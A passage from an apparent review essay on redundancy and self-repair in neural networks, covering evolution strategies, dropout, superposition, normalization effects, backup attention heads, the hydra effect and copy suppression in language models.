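where f is the score, ε is random noise and σ sets its size. Ordinary gradient methods improve f(θ), the score of the undisturbed network alone. On a ridge that rises as it narrows, a gradient method climbs to the top, while an evolution strategy with large σ stops where too many of its copies would fall off the sides.

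Lehman and colleagues tested this on networks of about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid walk. They compared evolution strategies with a gradient method called TRPO and with a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best. All three reached about the same score. To measure robustness, they took ten networks from each method, made 1,000 disturbed copies of each network, and divided the copies' median score by the original's score. The networks from evolution strategies were significantly more robust than those from the other two methods.

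The disturbances in this test were the same size as those the evolution strategy had used in training, so the result is what we would expect if robustness to weight noise has an adaptive origin. But the three methods differ in other ways too, and varying σ within one method would be a cleaner test. Surprisingly, TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never disturbs the weights at random. The genetic algorithm had needed mutations about a ninth the size of the test disturbances to train at all, which suggests that mutation and selection don't guarantee much robustness if the mutations are small.

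*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) questions how distinctive evolution strategies are. As the number of parameters grows, evolution strategies become equivalent to finite differences, a standard way of estimating a gradient from small changes, and both follow the ordinary gradient when σ is small. Lehman and colleagues agree that evolution strategies favor robustness only when σ is large enough.

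In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to solve small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 copies with noise added to their weights at each step. At the start, the noise hardly changed the average score. After 500 steps, copies with the same amount of noise scored far below the model they were copied from. Training with noise had not made the model robust to it, although the model's score could also fall further once it had learned to solve Sudoku.

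Yet the same model tolerated a great deal of random drift in its weights. Dailey and colleagues estimate that for every unit of distance the weights moved in a useful direction, they moved about 15,000 in irrelevant ones. Moving the weights of a model this size in most random directions seems to have very little effect. Removing an attention head is a highly specific change, so this tolerance is weak evidence about what would happen without the head. Neither study of evolution strategies removed a component.

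### Recovering from corrupted inputs

Language models often answer correctly even when words in the prompt are missing or misspelled. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this ability in five pretrained language models and in small transformers they trained themselves. The small transformers had attention layers but no MLPs, and they learned to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 by training only on clean sequences. Garg and Beck then replaced some of the numbers, for example with zeros.

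To find where the recovery happens, they ran a model on a corrupted sequence and replaced some of its internal values with those from a run on the clean sequence. In the first layer of the ten-layer transformer, inserting clean values at a corrupted position changed the correct answer's score about 20 times as much as inserting them at an uncorrupted position. A few layers later, the uncorrupted positions mattered more. By the last layers, nearly all the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed a similar shift.

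Garg and Beck also combined corrupted inputs with ablated heads. They ablated heads in one layer of the ten-layer transformer at a time, making some or all of that layer's eight heads attend equally to every earlier position. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the layers tested.

| Numbers replaced with zero | No heads ablated | All eight heads in one layer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
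| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

An average can make one vital layer hard to detect, but if ablating any single layer had reduced accuracy to zero, the average in the first row could not have exceeded 90%. So no single layer's attention pattern was essential for lightly corrupted sequences.

Combining corrupted inputs with ablation resembles a double knockout. If the same spare capacity handled both bad inputs and missing heads, using it for one should leave less for the other, so ablation should do more harm as corruption increases. The table shows no clear trend of this kind. This is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism because the ablation was mild, with the heads still passing on an average of their inputs and the other nine layers intact.

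Corrupted input and missing heads also call for different kinds of redundancy. In the sequence 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, where the 0 stands in place of a 6, the other numbers are enough to work out that the next one is 12. This redundancy is in the sequence, so a network with no spare heads could use it. When a head is missing, the input is intact and another part of the network has to do the head's job. Garg and Beck describe recovery from internal damage as a related but distinct problem.

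Their word "spontaneous" also needs qualifying, because the small transformers were trained with 10% dropout. This exposed the models to missing internal values during training, though not to corrupted sequences. Dropout could explain their tolerance of ablated heads, and perhaps some of their tolerance of missing numbers.

Garg and Beck showed that training a model on corrupted inputs makes it more tolerant of them. After further training on sequences with half the numbers replaced, the ten-layer model could lose 90% of the numbers before its accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 40% without the extra training. Its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. The head ablations used the model without this extra training. Repeating them on both versions would directly test for a congruent origin, since the versions differ in their exposure to corrupted inputs.

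A second test would check whether removing a head shifts the model's internal values in the same directions as corrupting its input, much as Ancel and Fontana compared the shapes of heated RNA molecules with those of mutants. In the ten-layer model, these values stayed close to those of the clean run when the model recovered and drifted away when it failed. If the directions match, one mechanism could plausibly correct both kinds of shift.

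### Interference between features

Superposition, in which features share neurons, can be used to argue for redundancy, based on how widely each feature is spread, or against it, based on how many features there are.

Suppose a feature gives each of 20 neurons a value of 1, and later layers use the average. Other features add either +1 or −1 to each neuron at random. On a single neuron, this interference can cancel the signal entirely. Averaged over all 20, it typically shifts the result by 1/√20, about 0.22. Losing one neuron lowers the signal by 1/20, or 0.05. A network that tolerates errors of 0.22 should be little affected by one of 0.05, so its tolerance of a missing neuron would be a byproduct of its tolerance of interference.

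Bereska and colleagues cite recent proofs that networks can compute accurately despite interference. The proofs show that this kind of solution is possible in principle, but not that training finds it.

The opposing argument is that losing a neuron removes more signal when a network holds more features than it has neurons. If *n* neurons hold *m* features and each feature uses *k* neurons, the average neuron serves *mk*/*n* features and carries 1/*k* of each. Losing it removes *m*/*n* features' worth of signal, whatever *k* is. With 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features, that is five features' worth, compared with one in a network with one feature per neuron.

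When each feature is spread over 20 neurons, damage that would have removed five features completely instead weakens 100 features by 5% each. This helps a great deal if later layers ignore small errors, and much less if the errors add up. Superposition can therefore soften the loss of a single neuron, but packing in more features uses room that could have held spare copies.

Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause large errors, is one way to change how many features a network stores. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features. In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. By the formula above, going from 100 features to 30 would reduce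 the average loss per missing neuron from 5 features' worth to 1.5.

The result is this clean partly because of the experiment's design. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, the attack could change an input by a total of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so a network could hardly have kept the weak features reliable. Bereska and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was hard or the network was small, but could increase it when the task was easy and the network had plenty of capacity.

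These experiments show that changing how a network is trained can change its superposition. They don't show how this affects robustness to losing a component, because a network could use the room left by dropped features for spare copies of others or leave it unused. Comparing superposition and robustness across the layers of one trained model would give only a correlation. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found the most features per neuron in the early MLP layers, but early layers differ from late ones in many other ways.

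Toy networks allow a better test, because making each feature active less often leads a network to store more features in the same neurons. Researchers could train a series of networks with increasingly rare features, delete neurons from each one, and record how many features are affected and how badly. If spreading features across neurons protects the network, each deletion should slightly affect many features, and later layers should be able to correct the damage. If packing many features into few neurons is the stronger influence, the total damage from each missing neuron should rise with the number of features stored.

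## Redundancy that comes from width, architecture and gradient descent

Neural networks often tolerate missing parts even when they are trained without added disturbances such as dropout, weight noise or corrupted inputs. If that tolerance is intrinsic, it should follow from the network's width, the way its parts connect and the way gradient descent changes its weights.

### Gradient descent on identical inputs

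In the earlier example, two units have identical values and their weights must sum to 1. Without dropout, the loss is (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)². Its slope is −2(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂) for both weights, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both. If both start at 0.01, both rise to 0.5 and stop there. The dropout penalty favors this same pair of weights, but here gradient descent reaches it without a penalty or missing units.

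Weights that start out unequal keep their difference. Weights that start at 0.02 and 0.01 end at 0.505 and 0.495, which is nearly an even split, but weights that start at 0.8 and −0.2 end at 1 and 0, so losing the first unit removes the whole output. A nearly even split therefore depends on small starting weights. Training on random batches of data doesn't change this, because identical inputs give both weights the same gradient noise.

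This example says little about deep networks, where a signal passes through several weights in a row. The slope for each weight is then proportional to the product of the others, so a path that starts with larger weights also learns faster. Suppose two paths carry the same signal, and every weight starts at 0.02 on one path and 0.01 on the other. With very small steps, their final contributions are:

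| Weights in a row on each path | Path starting at 0.02 | Path starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |

The same learning rule can produce an even split or a single winner, depending on the network's depth. Real networks also have nonlinear units and inputs that are similar but not identical, so experiments are needed to determine whether they end up with redundant parts.

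### Several heads for one job

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied redundancy in attention heads that formed without dropout. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever followed it, so after "A 0 B 1 A" it predicts 0. The researchers trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels were assigned at random for each sequence, so the network had to look up the answer within the sequence.

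The trained network was 99.99% accurate, and many of the eight heads in its second layer had become induction heads. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1%, while removing any other one of them made almost no difference. The researchers also tested single second-layer heads with the other seven switched off. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, and several other heads also did well. When only Head 3 was removed, the remaining heads together did about as well as Head 3 alone.

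Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them can change its output when another is missing, and the extra heads are not backups in the sense used here. Singh and colleagues describe the heads' contributions as additive, and together the heads contribute more than the network needs to answer correctly. If Head 3 gives the correct label a lead of 5 and the other heads add another 5, the network still answers correctly when either Head 3 or the group of other heads is removed.

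The network could learn the task without the extra heads. When the researchers kept only one second-layer head switched on throughout training, the network still reached near-perfect accuracy, whichever head they chose, but took longer. Extra heads apparently form because each one lowers the training loss. That makes their origin intrinsic, since nothing in training rewarded the network for working after a head was removed.

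When each head was trained alone, Head 3 learned fastest, and the researchers suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. Their simplified model of an induction circuit multiplies three learned quantities, and in the last row of the table above, the fastest learner in such a product ends up contributing almost everything. The real heads shared the work more evenly. One possible reason is that the loss keeps falling as the correct label's lead grows, so slower heads can still reduce it after Head 3 has mostly solved the task. The heads also seem to affect one another, since Head 1 became the second strongest although it was the third slowest when trained alone.

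### Why wide layers can lose many neurons

A layer with enough neurons can tolerate losing a large share of them if the remaining neurons are rescaled to compensate. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2019) proves this for networks trained with SGD.

In the simplest case, the output is the average of the contributions of N hidden neurons. As the layer gets wider and the training steps get smaller, the trained neurons behave more and more like independent draws from one distribution. Keeping M of them is like polling M people instead of N, and the average hardly changes if M is large. The change in loss is at most proportional to √(log M / M), plus a term that shrinks with the step size. This bound depends on how many neurons are left, not how many were removed. With 10,000 neurons left, the first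 term is about a seventh of what it is with 100.

The proof does not rely on noisy updates, because its guarantee gets stronger as the steps shrink and the noise fades. This is useful evidence for an intrinsic origin, since SGD's noise is otherwise hard to separate from SGD itself.

Shevchenko and Mondelli removed half the neurons from every hidden layer. With 3,200 neurons per layer, the error on handwritten digits rose from just under 2% to about 3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it rose from under 14% to under 16%. The error rose less in wider networks and more in deeper ones. With 12,800 neurons per layer, the error on CIFAR-10 rose by 1 percentage point in a three-layer network and by 3.6 points in a four-layer one.

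A damaged network would not normally be rescaled. Without rescaling, losing half the neurons in a network with one hidden layer roughly halves the score of every class but leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the network gives the same answer with less confidence.

Wide networks may also form groups of nearly identical neurons. Doimo and colleagues found this in 2022, according to *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025).

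Dropout can add to a network's intrinsic robustness. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) separately varied the share of neurons missing during training and during testing. They placed the breaking point where training on more digits began to raise the test loss instead of lowering it. Networks trained with 10% dropout reached this point only when about 60% of their neurons were missing during testing. Morcos and colleagues similarly found that networks tolerated far more deletion than was applied in training.

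Training with dropout still helped. When 70% of neurons were missing during testing, networks trained with less than about 25% dropout were past the breaking point, but those trained with 25% to 70% dropout were not. Networks trained with more than 70% dropout could not learn the task at all. Pan and colleagues found the same three regimes in networks with two to five hidden layers and 50 to 200 neurons per layer, although the boundaries moved.

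### Diffused redundancy

Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a layer's information survives in a random sample of its neurons. (Vedant Nanda is not the Neel Nanda who worked with Rushing.) In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, they examined 30 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They picked neurons at random from a network's last hidden layer and trained a linear probe on them, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. They left the network itself unchanged.

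For a layer of *n* neurons, their measure is

DR = 1 − *f*/*n*,

where *f* is the smallest number of random neurons that reaches, on average, a chosen fraction δ of the full layer's performance. A DR of 0.9 means that the probe can do without 90% of the neurons. Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so they tested a few sizes with five random samples of each.

ResNet50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 neurons in this layer. A probe trained on a random 20% of them, about 410 neurons, came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random samples gave very similar results, so the information was spread through the layer and not held by a few vital neurons. For δ = 0.9, the results on four image collections were:

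| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

ResNet50 can do without 90% of these neurons when sorting images into ten classes, but only 20% when telling 102 kinds of flower apart. Some of the apparent redundancy may therefore be like that of the yeast genes that are idle on glucose, since a layer trained to recognize a thousand kinds of object holds a lot of information that a ten-class task doesn't use. This can't explain all of the redundancy, because the researchers also found diffused redundancy on ImageNet, the dataset the layer was trained on.

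Redundancy also depended on width. It faded in versions of ResNet50 with narrower last layers, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed nearly all of them. In the wide layer, a large enough random sample of *k* neurons did about as well as the *k* directions in which the layer's activity varied most. This suggests that the activity varies mainly in far fewer directions than there are neurons, so many different samples can capture it.

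Changes to training had mixed effects on redundancy. Adversarial training and pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet both increased it. In the adversarially trained ResNet50, a sample of only 10% of the neurons scored above 0.9 on a measure of similarity to the whole layer, where 1 is a perfect match. Another network had learned to put the most useful information in its first few neurons, but random samples of its neurons still worked well.

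Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 10% to 80%, and another with DeCov, a penalty for correlated activity among neurons. They expected both methods to increase redundancy by pushing a layer to spread its information across its neurons. Neither made much difference, and dropout had almost no effect. They suggest that diffused redundancy may be inevitable in a sufficiently wide layer.

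This is good evidence that shared information does not depend on dropout, but weaker evidence about surviving damage. The researchers trained a new probe for each sample of neurons, whereas a damaged network keeps its old weights. In the two-weight example, a network with weights (1, 0) fails completely when it loses its first unit, yet a new probe could read the answer perfectly from the second. The probe test would give (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) the same score. Dropout could therefore change how later weights use the neurons, making the network much better at surviving their loss, without changing DR at all.

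An average can also hide uneven damage. As the researchers dropped neurons, accuracy fell mostly in a few classes, much as removing one detector from AlexNet mainly hurt its recognition of youth hostels.

### Repair by normalization

Some self-repair in a transformer comes from normalization. Before computing the final scores, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If removing a head makes the stream shorter, the network divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream contributes more to the scores.

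Rushing and Nanda worked out the effect for a head that has no later components except this normalization. If ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component changed its output. A chain of enzymes compensates for a weakened enzyme in a similarly automatic way.

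Normalization also raises the logits of other tokens. Suppose the nearest rival has a logit of 14 and the missing head contributed nothing to it. Normalization raises the rival's logit to 14.28, while the correct token's logit drops to 14.79. The correct token's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.51, a loss of almost the full 0.5. This kind of repair can therefore look substantial in a single logit but do little to protect the network's choice between two close candidates. It helps more against distant rivals, because it pushes them further behind.

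Removing a head's output shortens the stream when that output points the same way as the rest of the stream. If the stream has a length of 50 and the head's output contributes 1 of that, removing it leaves 49, and S/S′ is about 1.02. Removing an output of the same length at right angles to the rest would change the stream's length by only about 0.01. Heads with a large direct effect tend to point along the stream because other components are usually predicting the same token.

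Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one late head in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on about 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Across several models, they estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because it depends on how they handled extreme values. On each token, they set negative percentages to 0 and percentages above 100 to 100 before averaging. If the values on three tokens were −200%, 0% and 100%, the adjusted average would be 33% and the plain average −33%. The estimate also covers only the tokens where each head contributed most. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect rather than of the repair, so if half of the direct effect were repaired, normalization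 would account for 60% of that repair.

Researchers can remove this mechanism by holding S at its original value while they ablate a head. They might also use models without normalization, where any self-repair would have to come from other components. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) replaced layer normalization with a linear operation in all the GPT-2 models without a substantial loss of performance. But the replacement requires further training, and the resulting models differ systematically from the originals, so holding S fixed is the cleaner test.

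### Iterative inference

In other cases of self-repair, later components do change their behavior. One explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain.

A simplified network shows why it predicts self-repair. Suppose the output should be 1 and each of three layers adds half of what is still missing. The layers contribute 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, for a total of 0.875. Without the first layer, the second adds 0.5 and the third adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The first layer's direct effect was 0.5, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.125 because both later layers now contribute more. They follow the same rule as before, so this compensation doesn't require training with layers removed.

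The hypothesis can also explain backup heads. An earlier component writes a signal that a job, such as copying a name, needs doing. Several later heads can do it. The first to read the signal does the job and writes another signal marking it as done, which keeps the others from repeating it. If a researcher removes that head, the job is never marked as done, so the next capable head does it. The marker is useful in an intact network because repeated copying could overshoot the right answer.

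There is some direct evidence for such markers. Rushing and Nanda took the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied it by three and added it to the stream that the same head reads. The head then contributed less to the correct token, and less still when they added more. Other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some contributed more on some tokens and less on others, so this is not a general rule.

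The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small also fit the hypothesis. They sometimes move names on other text in the intact model, and they began to move names when the researchers gave them the stream that the ordinary name-movers take as input. They evidently had the ability already and were responding to a signal in the stream. But GPT-2 models were trained with dropout, which could partly explain why several heads learned the same function.

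Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or of the heads that pass on the previous token, although this is only an informal observation. The researchers suggest that such basic jobs may have dedicated heads. Other jobs need several steps in order, which makes them hard to repeat in later layers. In the name task, for instance, the heads that steer the name-movers away from the repeated name have to act before the name-movers do.

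The redundant induction heads that Singh and colleagues found are compatible with this, because the outputs of heads in one layer can add up without any head responding to the loss of another. Iterative inference needs capable heads in *successive* layers, so it may explain some self-repair but little of other kinds of redundancy.

### Layers that add little

A network can also survive the loss of a layer because the layer wasn't doing much. Many language models normalize the stream at the start of each layer, an arrangement called Pre-LN. Layer *l* computes

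*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *F*ₗ(LN(*h*ₗ₋₁)),

where *h* is the stream, LN is the normalization and *F*ₗ is the layer's own calculation. The layer receives an input of standard size, but the stream itself keeps growing. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far. After 4 layers the stream has a length of 2, so the next layer's addition is half as long as the stream. After 100 layers the length is 10, and the next addition is only a tenth as long. Late layers then have little influence on the stream's direction.

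*DepthBench* (2026) describes this weakening of deeper layers, which researchers call the "curse of depth" or "Pre-LN dilution". It explains that engineers accept the weakening because Pre-LN gives gradients a direct path through the network, which makes very deep models much more stable to train. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes the deeper layers as close to identity mappings, meaning their output is nearly the same as their input.

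If this explanation is right, moving the normalization should make removing a layer more damaging. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that removing a layer raised the loss more in a design that periodically normalizes the residual stream itself than in a comparable Pre-LN model. This fits an intrinsic origin, since changing the architecture changed the robustness.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained two 80-layer models on the same 250 billion tokens: a Pre-LN model and a design called Keel, which returns to normalizing after each addition. Removing early layers did more harm in Keel, so the placement of normalization again made a difference. But in both models, apart from the first few layers, which were indispensable, removing a layer did more damage the deeper it was. The layers whose removal did the least harm were therefore relatively early ones, which is the opposite of what the curse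 of depth predicts.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested a more targeted remedy, dividing each layer's normalized input by √*l* so that deeper layers add less to the stream and it grows more slowly. This brought no discernible benefit on three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. Adding layers gradually during training did increase their use, with or without the remedy. How a network is trained can therefore matter as much as where it normalizes, and the stream's growth is not enough to predict which layers are dispensable.

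The answer also depends on what happens after the removal. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested about 53,000 pruned models from four families, covering every possible choice of layer groups to remove. Without repair, it was best to remove layers from separate places. When the researchers replaced the missing layers with a linear map, it was best to remove one continuous block. Like a retrained probe, such a map shows how easily something else could do the missing layers' work, not how well the damaged network works by itself.

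Removing a part that seems unnecessary on one test may hurt performance on another. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* reports that pruning layers harms test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from reasoning more before it answers.

### Changing the architecture to change the redundancy

Redundancy between attention heads also depends on what the network learns from. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, compared how heads in different layers distribute their attention. Their similarity score is 1 when two heads have identical attention patterns and 0 when they attend to entirely different places. In a 24-layer BERT model, about 12 of the 16 heads in a typical layer scored 0.6 or more against their best match in the previous layer.

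This similarity comes partly from the structure of real language, not from the architecture alone. Heads with random weights attend to different places, and a model trained on random data had less similar heads than one trained on Wikipedia, whichever kind of text the researchers used for the comparison.

They then built models in which many heads copy the attention weights of an earlier layer instead of computing their own. These models performed as well as standard ones or better. Gradient descent had therefore produced similar weights across layers even though recomputing them apparently brought little benefit. The copying heads still read different information from the positions they attend to, so this result does not show that whole heads are interchangeable.

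An architecture can also make heads less alike. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, studied a design in which each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

attention = *A*₁ − λ*A*₂,

where the network learns the number λ. A head can then give a word a negative weight, which an ordinary head cannot do. In the model they trained, heads attended to more varied places and produced less similar outputs than in a standard transformer, and their importance was spread more evenly. This design has fewer effective heads, which might have explained the difference, but a standard transformer with fewer, wider heads was just as redundant as before.

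Less similar heads should be harder to replace, so comparing this design with the standard transformer could test whether similarity between heads protects a network. Researchers could train both on the same text, without dropout, until they predict it equally well, and then remove single heads and random groups of heads. Removing only single heads could mislead, because the differential design spreads importance more evenly. If similarity protects the standard transformer, its predictions should worsen less than the differential transformer's when groups of heads are removed.

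## The hydra effect: a test case without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small had backup heads because it was trained with 10% dropout, which would have optimized it to keep working when some of its parts failed. If this adaptive explanation is right, a language model trained without dropout should have no backups, or at least weaker ones.

They had reason to look for a special cause, since they argued in a footnote that ordinary training is unlikely to favor perfectly redundant parts. They added that redundancy is more likely on a narrow task, because two heads that do the same thing in sentences about names may do different things in other text. Heads with different everyday functions could therefore overlap on one task by accident, which might explain the redundancy without dropout.

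### A first check on GPT-Neo

A researcher then informally checked GPT-Neo, an open language model trained without dropout. The input was ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, so an induction head could predict the second half by copying from the first. Four heads in layer 6 had the attention pattern of induction heads. Removing one of them raised the loss, while removing the other three lowered it, so those three seemed slightly harmful. But once the first head was gone, removing the other three raised the loss, which means they had become useful.

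The researcher's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent. The evidence that it occurs is stronger than the evidence that it is reduced, because GPT-Neo and GPT-2 differ in much more than dropout. For example, GPT-Neo's token vectors share a large constant offset, and reading off its smaller versions' predictions before the last layer gives nonsense.

All four heads are in the same layer, so none of them could change its output when another was missing. The researcher guessed that the model used the three heads' outputs differently in the two conditions. If so, the compensation happened in later layers, and the three heads were not backups in the strict sense.

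The same discussion produced two explanations that don't involve dropout. The heads might have other main functions and help with this task only incidentally. Alternatively, the real unit might be a combination of heads in successive layers. Studying one head at a time would then be as misleading as studying one neuron when features share neurons.

### Removing layers from a model that never had dropout

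In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without any form of dropout, including stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball".

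For each prompt, the researchers ablated every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts from the same collection. They used 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results. They tracked the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability, measured relative to the average logit.

For most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also takes away information that later layers need. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the last layers.

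To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In one example they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the predicted token. The other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the token's score, and they now lowered it less.

### What the 92% and the 70% measure

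For each ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers:

compensation = Σ (change in later attention layers) + Σ (change in later MLP layers).

They then plotted this sum against the ablated layer's own direct effect, with one point per prompt. The relationship was closest for attention layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

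That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, a line would explain 100% of the variance even though 90% of the loss remained. The slope of the line measures completeness, and it was below 1 for every layer after the 13th. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there adds 2 to the token's logit, removing it lowers the logit by about 0.6.

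The 92% also has little to do with the hydra effect in the strict sense, in which a later *attention* layer contributes more. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably to the response. By layer 22, the MLP layers predicted the response better, and at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers subtracting less.

They use a small model to show why this distinction matters. One component outputs *x* = 1 and a later component adds *f*, so the result is *x* + *f*.

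| Later component | Result when intact | Result with *x* removed |
|---|---|---|
| Erases *x* (*f* = −*x*) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Replaces *x* when it is missing | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Removing *x* doesn't change the output in either row, in the first because none of *x*'s work was reaching the output, and in the second because another part has taken over that work. Real MLP layers erase only part of what earlier layers write, but even this partial erasure means the 70% overstates how much of the lost contribution another part supplied.

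Normalization can't explain this pattern. It multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so it would have raised the contributions of all the later attention layers, not mainly one of them. It would also have made the MLP layers' negative contributions more negative, but they became less negative.

### Copy suppression

Erasing what earlier layers have written can improve a model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out the function of one part that does this, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7). Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the model's score for the correct name.

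Early parts of the model often predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained. The head also reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it.

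Self-repair follows without any further mechanism. If a researcher removes the part that copies a word, head 10.7 has nothing to suppress. In the name task, the name-movers raise the correct name's score, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower it. Without the name-movers, these two heads lower the score less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later attention heads.

The suppressing heads also compensate for each other. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have the same function in the intact model. When head 10.7 is missing, the word it would have suppressed keeps its high score, so head 11.10 suppresses that word more.

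When the name-movers predict a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more, but the backup name-movers attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues also edited the name-movers' output to remove the part that points toward the correct name. This made little difference to most of the backups, so they must be responding to something else in that output. That would be consistent with a marker that the job is done, as in the iterative inference hypothesis, but the experiment did not identify the signal.

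Copy suppression doesn't depend on dropout either. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of it in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Dropout may explain the difference in strength, but so may the fact that GPT-2 uses one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them, while Pythia uses separate tables. Sharing a table tends to make GPT-2 predict the current token again, and suppressing heads might form partly to correct this.

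*Copy Suppression* also suggests that such heads form to correct naive copying, in which case they should appear after copying does. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports evidence on this timing from models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, the models went through a period when they chose the correct one of two names less often than chance. Each finished model has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. This head's effect was weak when performance was lowest and became strong at about the time performance recovered. In the smallest finished model, replacing the head's output with its average cut the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13.

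This head suppresses the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 suppresses the right one, so the two are not strictly comparable. But the timing fits the idea that training favors suppression because it corrects errors in the *intact* network. Self-repair from such heads has an intrinsic origin.

### What the Chinchilla result rules out

McGrath and colleagues write that they disproved the dropout hypothesis. They found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which disproves the general claim that language models repair themselves only because of dropout. It doesn't rule out that dropout contributed to self-repair in GPT-2 small, since the same effect can have different causes in different models.

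The two studies also differ in nearly everything else:

| | Wang and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Chinchilla family, 7 billion parameters |
| Task | Choosing between two names | Recalling facts |
| Part removed | Three attention heads | One whole layer |
| Replacement | Average output | Output on other prompts |
| Measure | Correct name's score minus the other name's | Score of the most likely token |

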